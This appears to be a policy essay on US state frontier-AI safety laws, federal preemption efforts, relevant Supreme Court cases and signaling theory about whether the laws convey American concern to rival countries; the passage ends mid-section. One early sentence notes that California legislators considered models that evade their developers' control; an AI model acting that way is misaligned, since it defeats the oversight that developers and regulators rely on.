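# State AI Safety Laws and Federal Preemption in the United States: Whose Concern Do the Laws Express?

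## State power, federal preemption and signals of concern

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws meant to reduce the chance that the most capable AI models contribute to a catastrophe. Since 2025, the White House and part of Congress have been trying to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. These efforts seem contradictory to a foreign government trying to judge how seriously the United States takes the danger. Whether they are contradictory depends partly on who has the power under the US Constitution to make binding rules for AI companies, and partly on what anyone can infer about a country's beliefs from the actions of individual parts of its government.

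The laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, legislators instead use the amount of computation that went into training, which a company can calculate. California's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Illinois law applies only where there is both heavy computing and more than $500 million in annual revenue (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Its reporting rules cover large-scale harms, such as a model helping a user make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon or carry out cyberattacks. California's legislators also considered models that evade their developers' control. Each law defines a catastrophe by its own figures for deaths or damage.

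Laws of this kind are a small part of state AI legislation. In *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025), the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, counted more than 149 key AI laws in at least 40 states since 2019, on matters such as healthcare and hiring. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the Justice Department has challenged in court, was about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Someone who objects to state AI laws in general may not have thought about mass casualties.

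### What a state can require, and what can displace it

States have a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare, called the police power, so they can regulate businesses without permission from Congress. The legislature passes a bill, the governor signs or vetoes it, and the state's attorney general typically enforces the laws that result. These laws can also apply to out-of-state companies that sell into the state. In 2023 the Supreme Court let stand California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states. The Constitution limits this reach, most clearly when a state discriminates against out-of-state businesses. Reach is a less pressing issue for AI than it was for pork, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California.

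What can displace a valid state law is federal law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal laws "the supreme Law of the Land", and judges in every state must follow them even where a state law conflicts. Lawyers call the displacement preemption. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides it into two kinds:

- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute that state laws on some subject give way.
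- Implied preemption: the statute has no such words that cover the case, but a court infers from its structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law. A court may find that federal rules fill a whole field, as they do for nuclear safety. Or it may find a conflict, because a company cannot obey both laws or because the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve.

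In both cases, courts look for the purpose of Congress. They have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to override the states' police power unless that purpose was "clear and manifest". Relying on this presumption is risky for a state because the Supreme Court has applied it unevenly and suggested in 2016 that it does not apply when a statute expressly preempts state law.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which a state AI law like Colorado's would be impliedly preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Six months earlier, in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation to Vermont legislators, Sehgal (2026) considered whether the commission's authority over deceptive practices displaces state AI laws and answered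 "probably not". No court has settled the question.

Preemption does not necessarily mean weak rules. Its supporters often want one national standard or think federal agencies have more expertise than states, while opponents value experimentation and rules made closer to voters. Congress can also choose floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum and lets stricter state rules stand. A moratorium goes further and would stop states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed period, even if no federal rule replaced them. An outside observer can therefore infer little from a vote for "preemption" without reading the bill.

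### Why an executive order is not enough

An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has legal force only if the president already has the power in question, either from Article II of the Constitution or from Congress (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). In the classic case, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order.

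Congress has not given the president the power to set aside state AI laws, so when Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against them in December 2025, he was in effect instructing his own departments. The order tells the attorney general to form a task force to sue states, but it gives the task force no new legal grounds for doing so. As the Brennan Center pointed out, the task force must show that a state law violates a federal statute or the Constitution. The Brennan Center is a sharp critic of the administration, but Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises businesses, agrees on this point. In *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025), the firm describes the order as not self-executing and expects state laws to stay in effect during any litigation. The Supreme Court had already stated the principle in *Kansas v. Garcia*, an unrelated case about identity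 theft, in which Alito (2020) wrote that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers".

Trump's order can still affect states. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money, and defending a lawsuit takes time and money even if the state wins. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law before any court had ruled on the suits the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It is hard to say how much the suits influenced that decision.

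### Chronology

- 29 September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models.
- July 2025: The Senate strips a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1, a defeat that Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) recalls.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, California's second attempt.
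- 19 November 2025: Republicans in Congress are again circulating preemption language, reports Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.
- December 2025: Congress leaves preemption out of the annual defense bill despite what Axios calls intense pressure from Trump and the tech industry.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365.
- Later in December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act.
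- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 20 March 2026: The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", in a framework that Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* quotes.
- 14 May 2026: Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signs the replacement for the state's AI Act.
- 2 June 2026: Trump orders agencies to develop a voluntary scheme for evaluating frontier models up to 30 days before release, and rules out mandatory licensing, as War on the Rocks describes.
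- 4 June 2026: Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.
- 1 July 2026: The Federal Trade Commission votes 2 to 0 to seek comment on its preemption statement, according to Broadband Breakfast.
- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs the Illinois law, SB 315, at a ceremony that WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) covered.
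- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.
- 15 November 2026: California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sues OpenAI over the testing of advanced models without adequate safeguards, and announces the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Trahan calls for floor preemption in the bill that grew out of the June draft, reports Broadband Breakfast.
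- Early December 2026: Congress has still not passed a statute that preempts the state laws, and Democrats are preparing to take over both chambers in January, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, note.

### Why a rival would care whether the concern is sincere

A government that believes AI could kill large numbers of people has a reason to accept limits on its own developers, at least if others accept them too. A rival that thinks American concern is sincere can hope for a deal that the United States would want to keep. A rival that thinks the concern is feigned will see American talk of safety as a trick to slow competitors down, and would naturally respond by speeding up its own AI development.

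In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that adversaries who expect the worst are more likely to act first, in the extreme case by going to war. They add that an adversary unsure about American capabilities and intentions may need only modest reassurance. Their subject is AI as an instrument of American power, which is different from fear of accidents or terrorist misuse. A government could sincerely have that fear while planning to dominate its rivals. In both cases, though, the rival has to judge an attitude that the other side may have reasons to misstate.

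A government's statements are weak evidence of its concern, because a government that feels none can make them just as easily. Scholars are therefore interested in costly signals, acts whose costs make an actor less willing to take them if it lacks the belief or intention they signal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two forms. Leaders sink costs when they bear them up front, for example by mobilizing troops. They tie their hands when they act in a way that will hurt them later if they go back on their word, typically because voters who heard the promise will punish them. A single act can do both. Mobilization costs money whatever happens next, but Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that it also makes victory more likely if war comes, so it changes what the leader will want to do later.

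Sunk costs and tied hands work as signals under different conditions. Suppose that being believed is worth S to a sincere government and F to one that is faking. A sunk cost c separates them only if F < c < S, so that only the sincere government will bear it. If F is bigger than S, no value of c will work. Patell and Guest think this is true of promises of restraint, since an aggressive state has the most to gain from being left in peace until it is far ahead. With tied hands, a penalty p falls only on a government that breaks its promise. The sincere government doesn't expect to incur it, and the faker is deterred if p is larger than the gain from cheating. With very powerful AI, that gain could be enormous. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States came out ahead.

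By this logic, a law that burdens a country's own AI companies looks like a good signal of concern. A government that only pretended to worry, in the hope that rivals would slow down, would not want to hold back the companies it wanted to win. But the signal is credible only if the burden is heavy enough to notice and the government suspected of pretending is the one that accepts it. With the state laws, legislators and governors take the political risk and developers pay for compliance, while the federal executive gives up nothing when a state passes a law that the executive opposes.

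*Decoding Intentions* brought this body of theory to AI policy. It is a 2023 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET used four mechanisms, Fearon's two and two more that Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, also analyzes:

- Tying hands, for example by publicly committing to test AI models.
- Sunk costs, such as licensing and registration requirements for algorithms, or large investments in testing facilities.
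- Installment costs, which the sender goes on paying in the future. Continued verification of AI systems is one example, and tools that account for the use of chips in data centers are another.
- Reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start but can partly recover later. CSET's examples include investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something by backing down. That definition fits tied-hands signals better than sunk-cost signals, whose costs the sender bears whether or not it backs down, so the broader definition above is safer. Of CSET's examples, licensing and registration come closest to the state laws, though a reporting law imposes both a one-time cost to set up a compliance process and a continuing cost to run it.

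CSET also warns that not all signals are intentional, and that signals can reinforce or contradict one another. Both warnings apply here. Dougherty reported that when Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he complained that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation". He was addressing Washington and Illinois voters. A foreign ministry can still learn something from the signature, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a message to foreign governments, or to treat Illinois and the White House as a single government contradicting itself.

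### Three questions an observer may be asking

The question "Does the United States care about catastrophic AI risk?" can mean at least three things, and the state laws are much better evidence on some than on others.

The state laws are almost no evidence of what the present administration believes, since the federal executive neither wrote them nor wants them. Its own acts are better evidence, though they are also hard to interpret. The voluntary evaluation scheme of June 2026 was a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had withdrawn, according to Koonin, because he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership. A president might give that reason whether he thought the danger was imaginary or thought it was real but feared losing the lead more.

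Standard models of signaling assume that a state's aims stay fixed, but officials leave and the ones who stay change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem and offer it as a reason for rivals to distrust American reassurance. The problem also seems to apply in the other direction, since a government with no interest in limits can be replaced by one that has some. A later president can revoke an executive order, so Trump's orders are weak evidence of what his successors would accept. State laws are somewhat better evidence, because they show what elected politicians in three large states were willing to support publicly.

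Observers can determine American developers' obligations without knowing what anyone believes. A state law binds the companies it covers until the legislature changes it, a court strikes it down or Congress preempts it. For some foreign governments, these obligations may matter most. Patell and Guest cite research in which Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

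An observer in December 2026 might consistently conclude that the administration has little interest in binding rules, that a later government might well accept some, and that the largest developers already have legal duties to disclose and report. These conclusions also won't all change together. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which is some evidence of what a future government might accept. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so the new majority will find it much harder to change developers' legal duties.

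## The view that only the national government speaks for the country

A foreign ministry could reasonably decide to ignore the state laws altogether. Three premises would support that decision:

1. The Constitution gives foreign policy to the national government.
2. An observer needs to predict national conduct, such as which agreements the United States will sign and keep, and what its armed forces will do with AI.
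3. A law that the national government is trying to remove is no evidence of that conduct.

Anyone who accepts all three should treat California's SB 53 much as a diplomat would treat a change to the state's building code. The law may matter a great deal to the companies that must comply, but it isn't part of American policy.

### The one-voice doctrine

Much law supports the premise about the Constitution. Article I, section 10 forbids states to enter into "any Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation" and requires Congress's consent for any "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 against leaving the peace of the whole country "at the disposal of a part", since foreign powers would hold the union answerable for its members' conduct.

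A state can also disturb foreign relations by passing an ordinary law. The Supreme Court has struck down several such laws on the theory that the nation should speak to other countries with one voice.

The Court went furthest in *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968). An Oregon resident had died in 1962 without a will, and the only heirs lived in East Germany. Under Oregon law, foreign heirs had to prove that Americans had matching inheritance rights in their country, that Americans could receive payments from estates there, and that their own government would not confiscate the money. If they failed and no one else was eligible, the state took the property. To apply these tests, Oregon judges had to decide whether communist governments respected rights and whether their officials told the truth. The judges believed the Polish ambassador but gave little weight to Czechoslovak officials, and the Supreme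 Court suspected that such decisions really depended on how tense the Cold War was at the time. It ruled that Oregon had intruded on foreign affairs, which belong to the president and Congress. The Justice Department had told the Court that it saw no undue interference with foreign relations in this case, but Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurring opinion that the division of power could not depend on "the shifting winds at the State Department".

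Massachusetts lost on narrower grounds. In 1996 it barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, then under military rule, with exceptions for medical supplies and for cases where the next-lowest bid was more than 10 percent higher. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions, gave the president discretion to tighten or waive them, and told him to work out a joint strategy with other countries. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court found that the state law undermined this federal statute in three ways:

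- The state law had no end date, so the president could not offer Burma's rulers full relief in return for reform.
- It penalized companies and contracts that Congress had deliberately spared.
- It weakened the president's ability to "speak for the Nation with one voice".

The Court had concrete evidence of diplomatic harm. Japan, the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had protested, and Japan and the EU had filed complaints against the United States at the World Trade Organization. Alan Larson, an assistant secretary of state, said that high-level talks with EU officials had often been about the Massachusetts law instead of Burma.

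The American Society of International Law's *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law* says that because the Court relied on a federal statute, it left "largely untouched" the wider question of what foreign policy states may make for themselves. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* describes a broader reading, held by some observers, that the Court was protecting the president's primacy even where Congress lacks the will to preempt state laws expressly. Congress has so far lacked that will on AI, so the broad reading should appeal to the White House. But the president's power was at its height in *Crosby* because Congress had told him to lead on Burma, and Congress has given him no such mandate to override the states on frontier AI.

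*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the case that most resembles the AI dispute, because it was also about a disclosure law. In 1999 California required insurers to disclose, for a public registry, every policy that they or any related company had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. Insurers that refused would lose their licenses. The legislature wanted to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs collect on policies that insurers had never paid.

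President Bill Clinton's administration was instead negotiating an agreement under which the German government and German companies would put 10 billion marks into a foundation, while a voluntary international commission handled insurance claims. Stuart Eizenstat, the deputy Treasury secretary, warned California's governor that the law might derail the agreement. Justice David Souter wrote that the state wanted to use "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves". The Court held by 5 votes to 4 that California's law conflicted with the foreign policy behind the final agreement, even though the agreement had no clause preempting state laws.

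A federal lawyer could try to adapt that sentence to the state AI laws, which compel large developers to make disclosures, while the evaluation scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary. But the president's gentle approach in *Garamendi* was part of agreements with Germany and other countries, and a domestic program for American companies isn't foreign policy in the same sense. The Court also stressed that California had singled out insurance policies that European companies sold to Europeans at least 55 years earlier, and it contrasted this with a generally applicable law on selling securities. The Oregon, Massachusetts and California laws were all aimed at governments or events abroad. The frontier AI laws are about how companies that do business in a state manage a dangerous product, which is much closer to what states have always regulated.

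That could change if a president signed an agreement with a country such as China or Britain that depended on developers volunteering information. A state law that compelled them to publish more might then be at serious risk of preemption.

The cases support the premise that foreign policy belongs to the national government, but they are weaker support for ignoring what states do, because foreign governments noticed and complained in all three disputes. Bulgaria raised the inheritance problem with the State Department, the EU's ambassador wrote to the governor of Massachusetts, and Germany and Switzerland protested against California's insurance law. If nobody abroad paid attention to state laws, the Supreme Court would have had little reason to restrain them. However, the European governments knew that Massachusetts and the federal government disagreed. They were objecting to what a state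 was doing to their companies, and they could do that without a theory of what Americans in general believed.

### Responsibility and control

International law might seem to count against the view, because it treats a state's acts as the country's own. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted the Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. Under Article 4, the conduct of any government organ counts as the country's act, whether the organ belongs to the central government or to a "territorial unit" such as California. ("State" in the Articles means a country.) The Commission explains in its commentary that a country can't escape responsibility by pointing out that its constitution makes the organ independent. Japan and the EU therefore brought their trade complaints against the United States, although Massachusetts had written the law and the State Department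 disliked it.

Article 4 is only about who has to answer for a violation, so it doesn't show that SB 53 is an American act and therefore a sign of American concern. Under the Articles, responsibility results "exclusively from a wrongful act", and making developers report accidents doesn't, on its face, wrong any other country. Responsibility also doesn't imply intention, since the United States can be responsible for something that its national government opposed and tried to stop.

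The national government can also fail to stop a state from defying it. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans by not telling them that they could contact their consulate, and that American courts had to reconsider their convictions and sentences. One of them, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas for murder. President George W. Bush said in a 2005 memorandum that state courts would comply, but the Texas courts refused. Ted Cruz, then the state's solicitor general and now a senator who wants to preempt state AI laws, argued the case for Texas in the Supreme Court.

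Texas won in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) and executed Medellín that August. The Court accepted that Bush had "plainly compelling" reasons, including good relations with other governments. But the treaties were not self-executing, meaning they have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them, and the president could not implement them himself. The Court also read *Garamendi* narrowly, as one of a line of cases about agreements that settle civil claims between citizens of one country and the government or citizens of another.

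Here the president had spoken for the nation, but this did not change what Texas did. An observer who watches only the national government may therefore misjudge how the country will act, because the United States sometimes needs its states' cooperation to keep a promise. A rival country negotiating over AI should want to know whether the president can keep a promise alone or needs Congress.

State laws can also affect what a president has to offer other countries. Souter argued in *Crosby* that a president bargains best when he can offer access to the whole national economy, without exceptions made by individual states. The same reasoning applies, somewhat awkwardly, to AI safety. A president who hoped to get something from China in return for binding rules on American developers would have less to offer, because California has already imposed some of those rules without getting anything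 in return. This gives even a president who is worried about catastrophe a reason to dislike state laws, but only if he is considering such a deal.

### California's carbon market

California has had more success with climate policy. Its cap-and-trade program limits total greenhouse gas emissions and issues allowances that companies can buy and sell. Quebec has a program too, and since 2014 companies in either place have been able to use allowances from the other. The two governments sell allowances at joint auctions, and the first 21 raised about $12 billion for California. In September 2017, a few months after Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, California signed a new version of its arrangement with Quebec that added Ontario. The Justice Department sued California over the arrangement two years later.

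Judge William Shubb, of a federal trial court in California, ruled for the state twice. In March 2020, he held in *United States v. California* (2020) that the arrangement was not a treaty in the constitutional sense, a term that covers agreements such as military alliances, transfers of sovereignty and general trading privileges. California and Quebec had each written their own program and could change it at will. California had amended its rules more than five times without consulting Quebec, and Ontario had quit in 2018 without notice. Shubb also found that the deal was not a compact requiring Congress's consent, because the Supreme Court requires consent only for agreements that encroach on federal sovereignty, as Legal Planet's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Cap-and-Trade Lawsuit Against California* (2020) explains.

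The federal lawyers cited a promising 2007 remark by the Supreme Court that Massachusetts "cannot negotiate an emissions treaty with China or India", but Shubb called it "a stray comment". They also submitted defiant statements by Governor Jerry Brown about Trump's climate policy, which Shubb set aside as "typical political hyperbole". An observer might likewise discount what governors say when they sign AI bills.

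In July 2020 Shubb also rejected the argument from the one-voice cases. The administration claimed that California was interfering with the withdrawal from Paris and with negotiations for a better deal, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Track* (2020). But Shubb wrote that it had "no concrete evidence" of this, in a passage quoted by Legal Planet. In *Crosby*, by contrast, the State Department could point to formal protests and to talks that the Massachusetts law had disrupted. Anyone who challenged SB 53 as an intrusion on foreign policy would probably need similar evidence.

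The administration appealed. The Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. California* records that all the parties agreed to end the appeal in April 2021, three months after Joe Biden took office. IETA, an emissions-trading association that had joined the case on California's side, credited the new administration. So no appeals court ruled on the merits, and Shubb's decision doesn't bind other judges. The market has survived and is growing. In September 2026, with Trump back in the White House, Newsom authorized California to link with Washington State's market, which the governments expect to do in 2027. The Washington Governor's Office's *Washington Governor Bob Ferguson and California Governor Gavin Newsom take next steps* (2026) describes the three jurisdictions together as equivalent to the world's third-largest economy.

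California could perhaps do something similar for AI, for example by agreeing with the EU or a Canadian province to recognize each other's safety reports. To be legally safe, each side would have to keep its own rules and be free to leave. But an agreement that either side can leave is a weak commitment, as Ontario showed. A rival country that wanted assurance about American AI in a crisis would get little from a deal with California.

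### Which AI projects a state can regulate

Foreign policy is a poor guide to what American developers have to do. Most of the leading ones are based in California, and Microsoft and Amazon, which are based in Washington State, sell to Californians. A developer that moved to Texas would probably still be subject to SB 53 unless it also gave up its customers in California, the country's most populous state. Rival countries watch the progress of these leading companies most closely, and the companies have to obey the state laws whether or not the president approves.

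The companies' obligations are modest. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and public bodies get some power to check the companies' claims. A foreign government can learn a good deal from these disclosures about how companies say they manage risk, but it shouldn't take a disclosure law as a promise that they will slow down.

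States may not regulate federal operations, including the national government's own AI projects, unless Congress lets them. The Supreme Court built this rule on *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), which held that a state could not tax a bank that Congress had created. In 1920 the Court decided that Maryland could not require the driver of a federal mail truck to have a state driver's license. If the Pentagon or a national laboratory trained a frontier model with its own staff, California could not make it publish a safety plan.

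It is harder to say when state law applies to private companies that work for the federal government. A state's general rules usually apply to federal contractors as long as the state doesn't single them out. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington State law that singled them out by making it easier for federal contract workers at Hanford, a former plutonium plant, to claim compensation. A rule that looks neutral can also fail if it would give a state control over a federal function. In the same year, the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state's ban on private detention centers probably could not apply to companies that detain immigrants for the federal government.

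By analogy, a developer that sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to everyone else presumably keeps its state duties for that model. But secrecy rules would prevent the developer from telling a state office much about a classified version that it built to military specifications, and if California insisted, a court would probably side with the Pentagon.

How much this gap matters depends on what a government fears. The state laws cover many of the relevant projects if it fears an accident at an American company or terrorists using an American model, but almost none if it fears American AI in weapons, espionage or cyberattacks. Every developer in California could comply with SB 53 while the armed forces used the same companies' technology in ways no state official knew about. States also have no say over exports of AI chips, which the federal government controls and which affect a rival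 such as China far more directly than any safety report does.

### This administration and later ones

The view is right that the state laws don't express what the present administration believes, but this hardly needs an argument from constitutional law, since Trump opposes them. His opposition doesn't prove that he is unconcerned. The White House argues for a single national rule, which someone very worried about catastrophe might also want.

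But the administration isn't the whole national government. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board*, a 1994 case about a California tax on multinational companies. Foreign governments and the executive had objected to the tax, but the Court gave their complaints no weight because Congress had considered both positions and acted against them. In *Crosby* it added that Congress doesn't approve a state law merely by failing to preempt it. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium in 2025 therefore doesn't protect state AI laws in court. It is still a good reason not to say that "the national government" is trying to remove them, since the president has been trying and Congress has repeatedly declined to help.

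The view is a much less reliable guide to later administrations, because it treats the current president's opposition as permanent. A foreign climate ministry that took the 2019 suit against California for settled American policy would have been wrong within 18 months. One that took Biden's return to the Paris agreement as settled would have been wrong by January 2025, when Trump ordered a second withdrawal. California's carbon market stayed in place throughout. State politicians also become national ones, and four of the eight people who have been president since 1977 had been governors.

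The carbon market is equally a reason not to expect Washington to follow. California passed the law behind it in 2006, and twenty years later Congress has still not created a national market. *Trust but Verify* expresses the hope that California's experience with SB 53 will provide evidence for federal policy. It may, particularly if AI incidents become more frequent and more serious, as the paper predicts, but a large state can act on a concern for decades without the country taking it up.

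## The view that state laws show a concern Washington does not voice

People who take the state laws as evidence of American concern claim only that the country holds several opinions and that the White House expresses one of them. Their claim doesn't depend on Congress following California. California, New York and Illinois together have about 72 million people, more than France, and their elected legislatures and governors approved the laws. Probably few voters in those states were thinking about frontier models when they voted, but the same is true of the people who elected the president.

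People who hold this view can also point out that Pritzker signed the Illinois law after Trump had threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. Passing a law under those conditions arguably takes more resolve than passing one with Washington's approval. State politics can also become national politics, because legislators run for Congress, governors run for president, and members of Congress borrow from state statutes. A foreign ministry that waits for the White House to voice concern may therefore notice it years late.

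### Two-level games

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, criticized treating a country as a single actor. He argued that leaders disagree about the national interest on nearly every important issue, so "the state" should be a plural noun. He cited Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that top decision-makers were divided in half of the international crises they studied. Snyder and Diesing concluded that outsiders who understand the bargaining inside each government can predict the outcome of a crisis significantly better.

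Putnam's main example is a summit held in Bonn in 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national output, the United States agreed to lift controls on domestic oil prices, and Japan agreed to aim for 7 percent growth. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy for domestic reasons but could not get it adopted until foreign pressure helped them prevail. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, pretended to be reluctant but privately favored the stimulus. American negotiators occasionally invited other governments to press them harder on oil imports. A foreign ministry that had dismissed these minorities because they were losing at home would not have predicted the deal.

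Putnam describes such negotiations as a game on two levels. At Level I, negotiators for the two countries work out a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents accept or reject it. A country's win-set is the set of Level I agreements that would get the necessary majority in a yes-or-no vote at Level II. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. But a larger win-set also weakens a negotiator's bargaining position, because someone who could get almost anything approved at home can't credibly refuse an offer by saying constituents would reject it.

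State laws could enlarge the American win-set for an agreement on frontier AI. Constituents compare a proposed agreement with what they would have without it, and a large developer in California already has to publish its safety plans. An agreement that required the same of American and Chinese developers would add little to the Californian company's obligations, so it would have less reason to lobby against ratification than it would without the state law. The laws could also rule out some agreements, because members of Congress from California or New York might refuse to vote for one that replaced their state's rules with weaker ones.

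Putnam argues that a divided country can be easier to make a deal with than a united one. His example fits the dispute over preemption well. Suppose that agreement A would replace state AI laws with a single national standard, while agreement B would leave stricter state laws in place. Suppose also that 45 percent of constituents want A but prefer no agreement to B, another 45 percent want B but prefer no agreement to A, and the last 10 percent prefer B but would accept either. Each agreement then beats no agreement by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can win approval for whichever one the other country will sign. If the first group made up 90 percent instead, only A could pass. But a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 55 percent is not enough, and American divisions over AI would help only with an agreement that Congress could approve by a simple majority.

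States also don't ratify anything the way the Senate does. The three with frontier AI laws have about a fifth of the country's population but elect 6 of its 100 senators, and 34 senators can block a treaty. Putnam does count informal ratification, as when labor unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity program their government has promised the International Monetary Fund. Texas had that kind of power in the Medellín case, because President Bush's promise depended on its courts. But an AI agreement would mainly bind companies, and Congress can regulate companies directly. So in Putnam's terms, the state laws matter mostly as evidence of what constituents would accept, and they are much better evidence about Californians than about Texans.

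The chief negotiator also has a veto, because a president who dislikes an agreement can refuse to pursue it even if it would pass. Putnam's example is the Treaty of Versailles. He says perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted it in 1919 with reservations acceptable to Britain and France, but President Woodrow Wilson told the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." Trump likewise doesn't have to negotiate any agreement, no matter how many California's politicians would support.

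### Dissent as a source of information

Putnam was mainly interested in what a divided country can agree to. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz studied what a rival can learn from watching that country's politicians disagree. His *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998) models a country that is considering the use of force. The government decides whether to threaten a rival, and an opposition party publicly supports or opposes the threat. The rival considers both positions when deciding whether to resist. Voters later judge the two parties by the outcome.

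The opposition party's position is informative because the party acts in its own interest. It will back the threat to share the credit if it expects an easy and popular victory, but will publicly oppose the war in the hope of winning votes later if it expects a damaging failure. The rival can therefore take dissent as a sign that the government may be bluffing, and support as a sign that it probably isn't. Schultz named these the restraining and confirmatory effects in his later book, *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001).

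The book includes statistical tests on roughly 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984. Schultz estimated that, all else equal, a country's switch to democracy cuts its probability of starting a crisis by a third to a half. He also found that rivals were less likely to resist democracies' threats. The model predicts both results, though democracies differ from other countries in many ways besides having a legal opposition. Ramsay's *Politics at the Water's Edge* presents a later model in which domestic opposition can also reveal a leader's private information to a rival.

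Schultz's model rests on a general result about information, that two sources with conflicting interests are more informative than one. Each has a reason to expose what the other would like to hide, and when they agree, a listener has good grounds to believe them. This part of the model applies to the states. If a later president proposed that the United States and China both limit the training of the most dangerous models, Chinese officials might suspect a trick to slow China down. They would have less reason to suspect one if American states had already been imposing duties on American developers for years. The White House's opposition to those states would weaken the suspicion further, because Washington could hardly have staged the laws for a foreign audience while trying to get rid of them. And if the present administration told Beijing that Americans consider the whole danger imaginary,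 the laws would be a reason to doubt that claim.

The rest of the model fits badly. Schultz's opposition is a national party that could take over the government, and it speaks about a particular threat in an international crisis. The state laws are standing rules for companies, and nobody passed them to influence a confrontation abroad. Levy and Mabe, in *Politically Motivated Opposition to War*, identify several assumptions that limit the model even on its home ground, and the federal-state split violates most of them:

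- The opposition has the same information as the government. Governors don't have intelligence agencies, and the voluntary evaluation scheme gives federal officials, not state ones, a look at models before release.
- The parties care only about winning office, in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. Some sponsors of state laws may simply be afraid of the technology.
- The parties compete for the same voters. Pritzker answers to the voters of Illinois, a state that Trump lost in all three of his elections.

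Levy and Mabe define opposition more broadly, to include groups organized along federal or sectional lines. One of their examples is the Federalist Party before the War of 1812. The Federalists at first supported a tougher line, hoping to deter Britain, then opposed the war when this failed. They were strongest in New England, where the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused federal requests for militia. The British could see from this that the country was badly divided. The war still lasted two and a half years.

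Schultz's theory is also about threatening a rival rather than reassuring it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder, partly because the receiver often can't tell which issue motivated a cooperative act. A government that makes a threat over territory wants everyone to know that it cares about the territory. But a Chinese official who reads SB 53 may struggle to tell whether its supporters feared a catastrophe, distrusted big technology companies or disliked Trump.

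### What federal opposition adds

The argument from resolve is that states that pass AI safety laws despite federal threats probably care more about AI risk, since states that care only a little should decide that a law isn't worth a lawsuit. The argument applies least to California, the only one of the three states to act before Trump's executive order.

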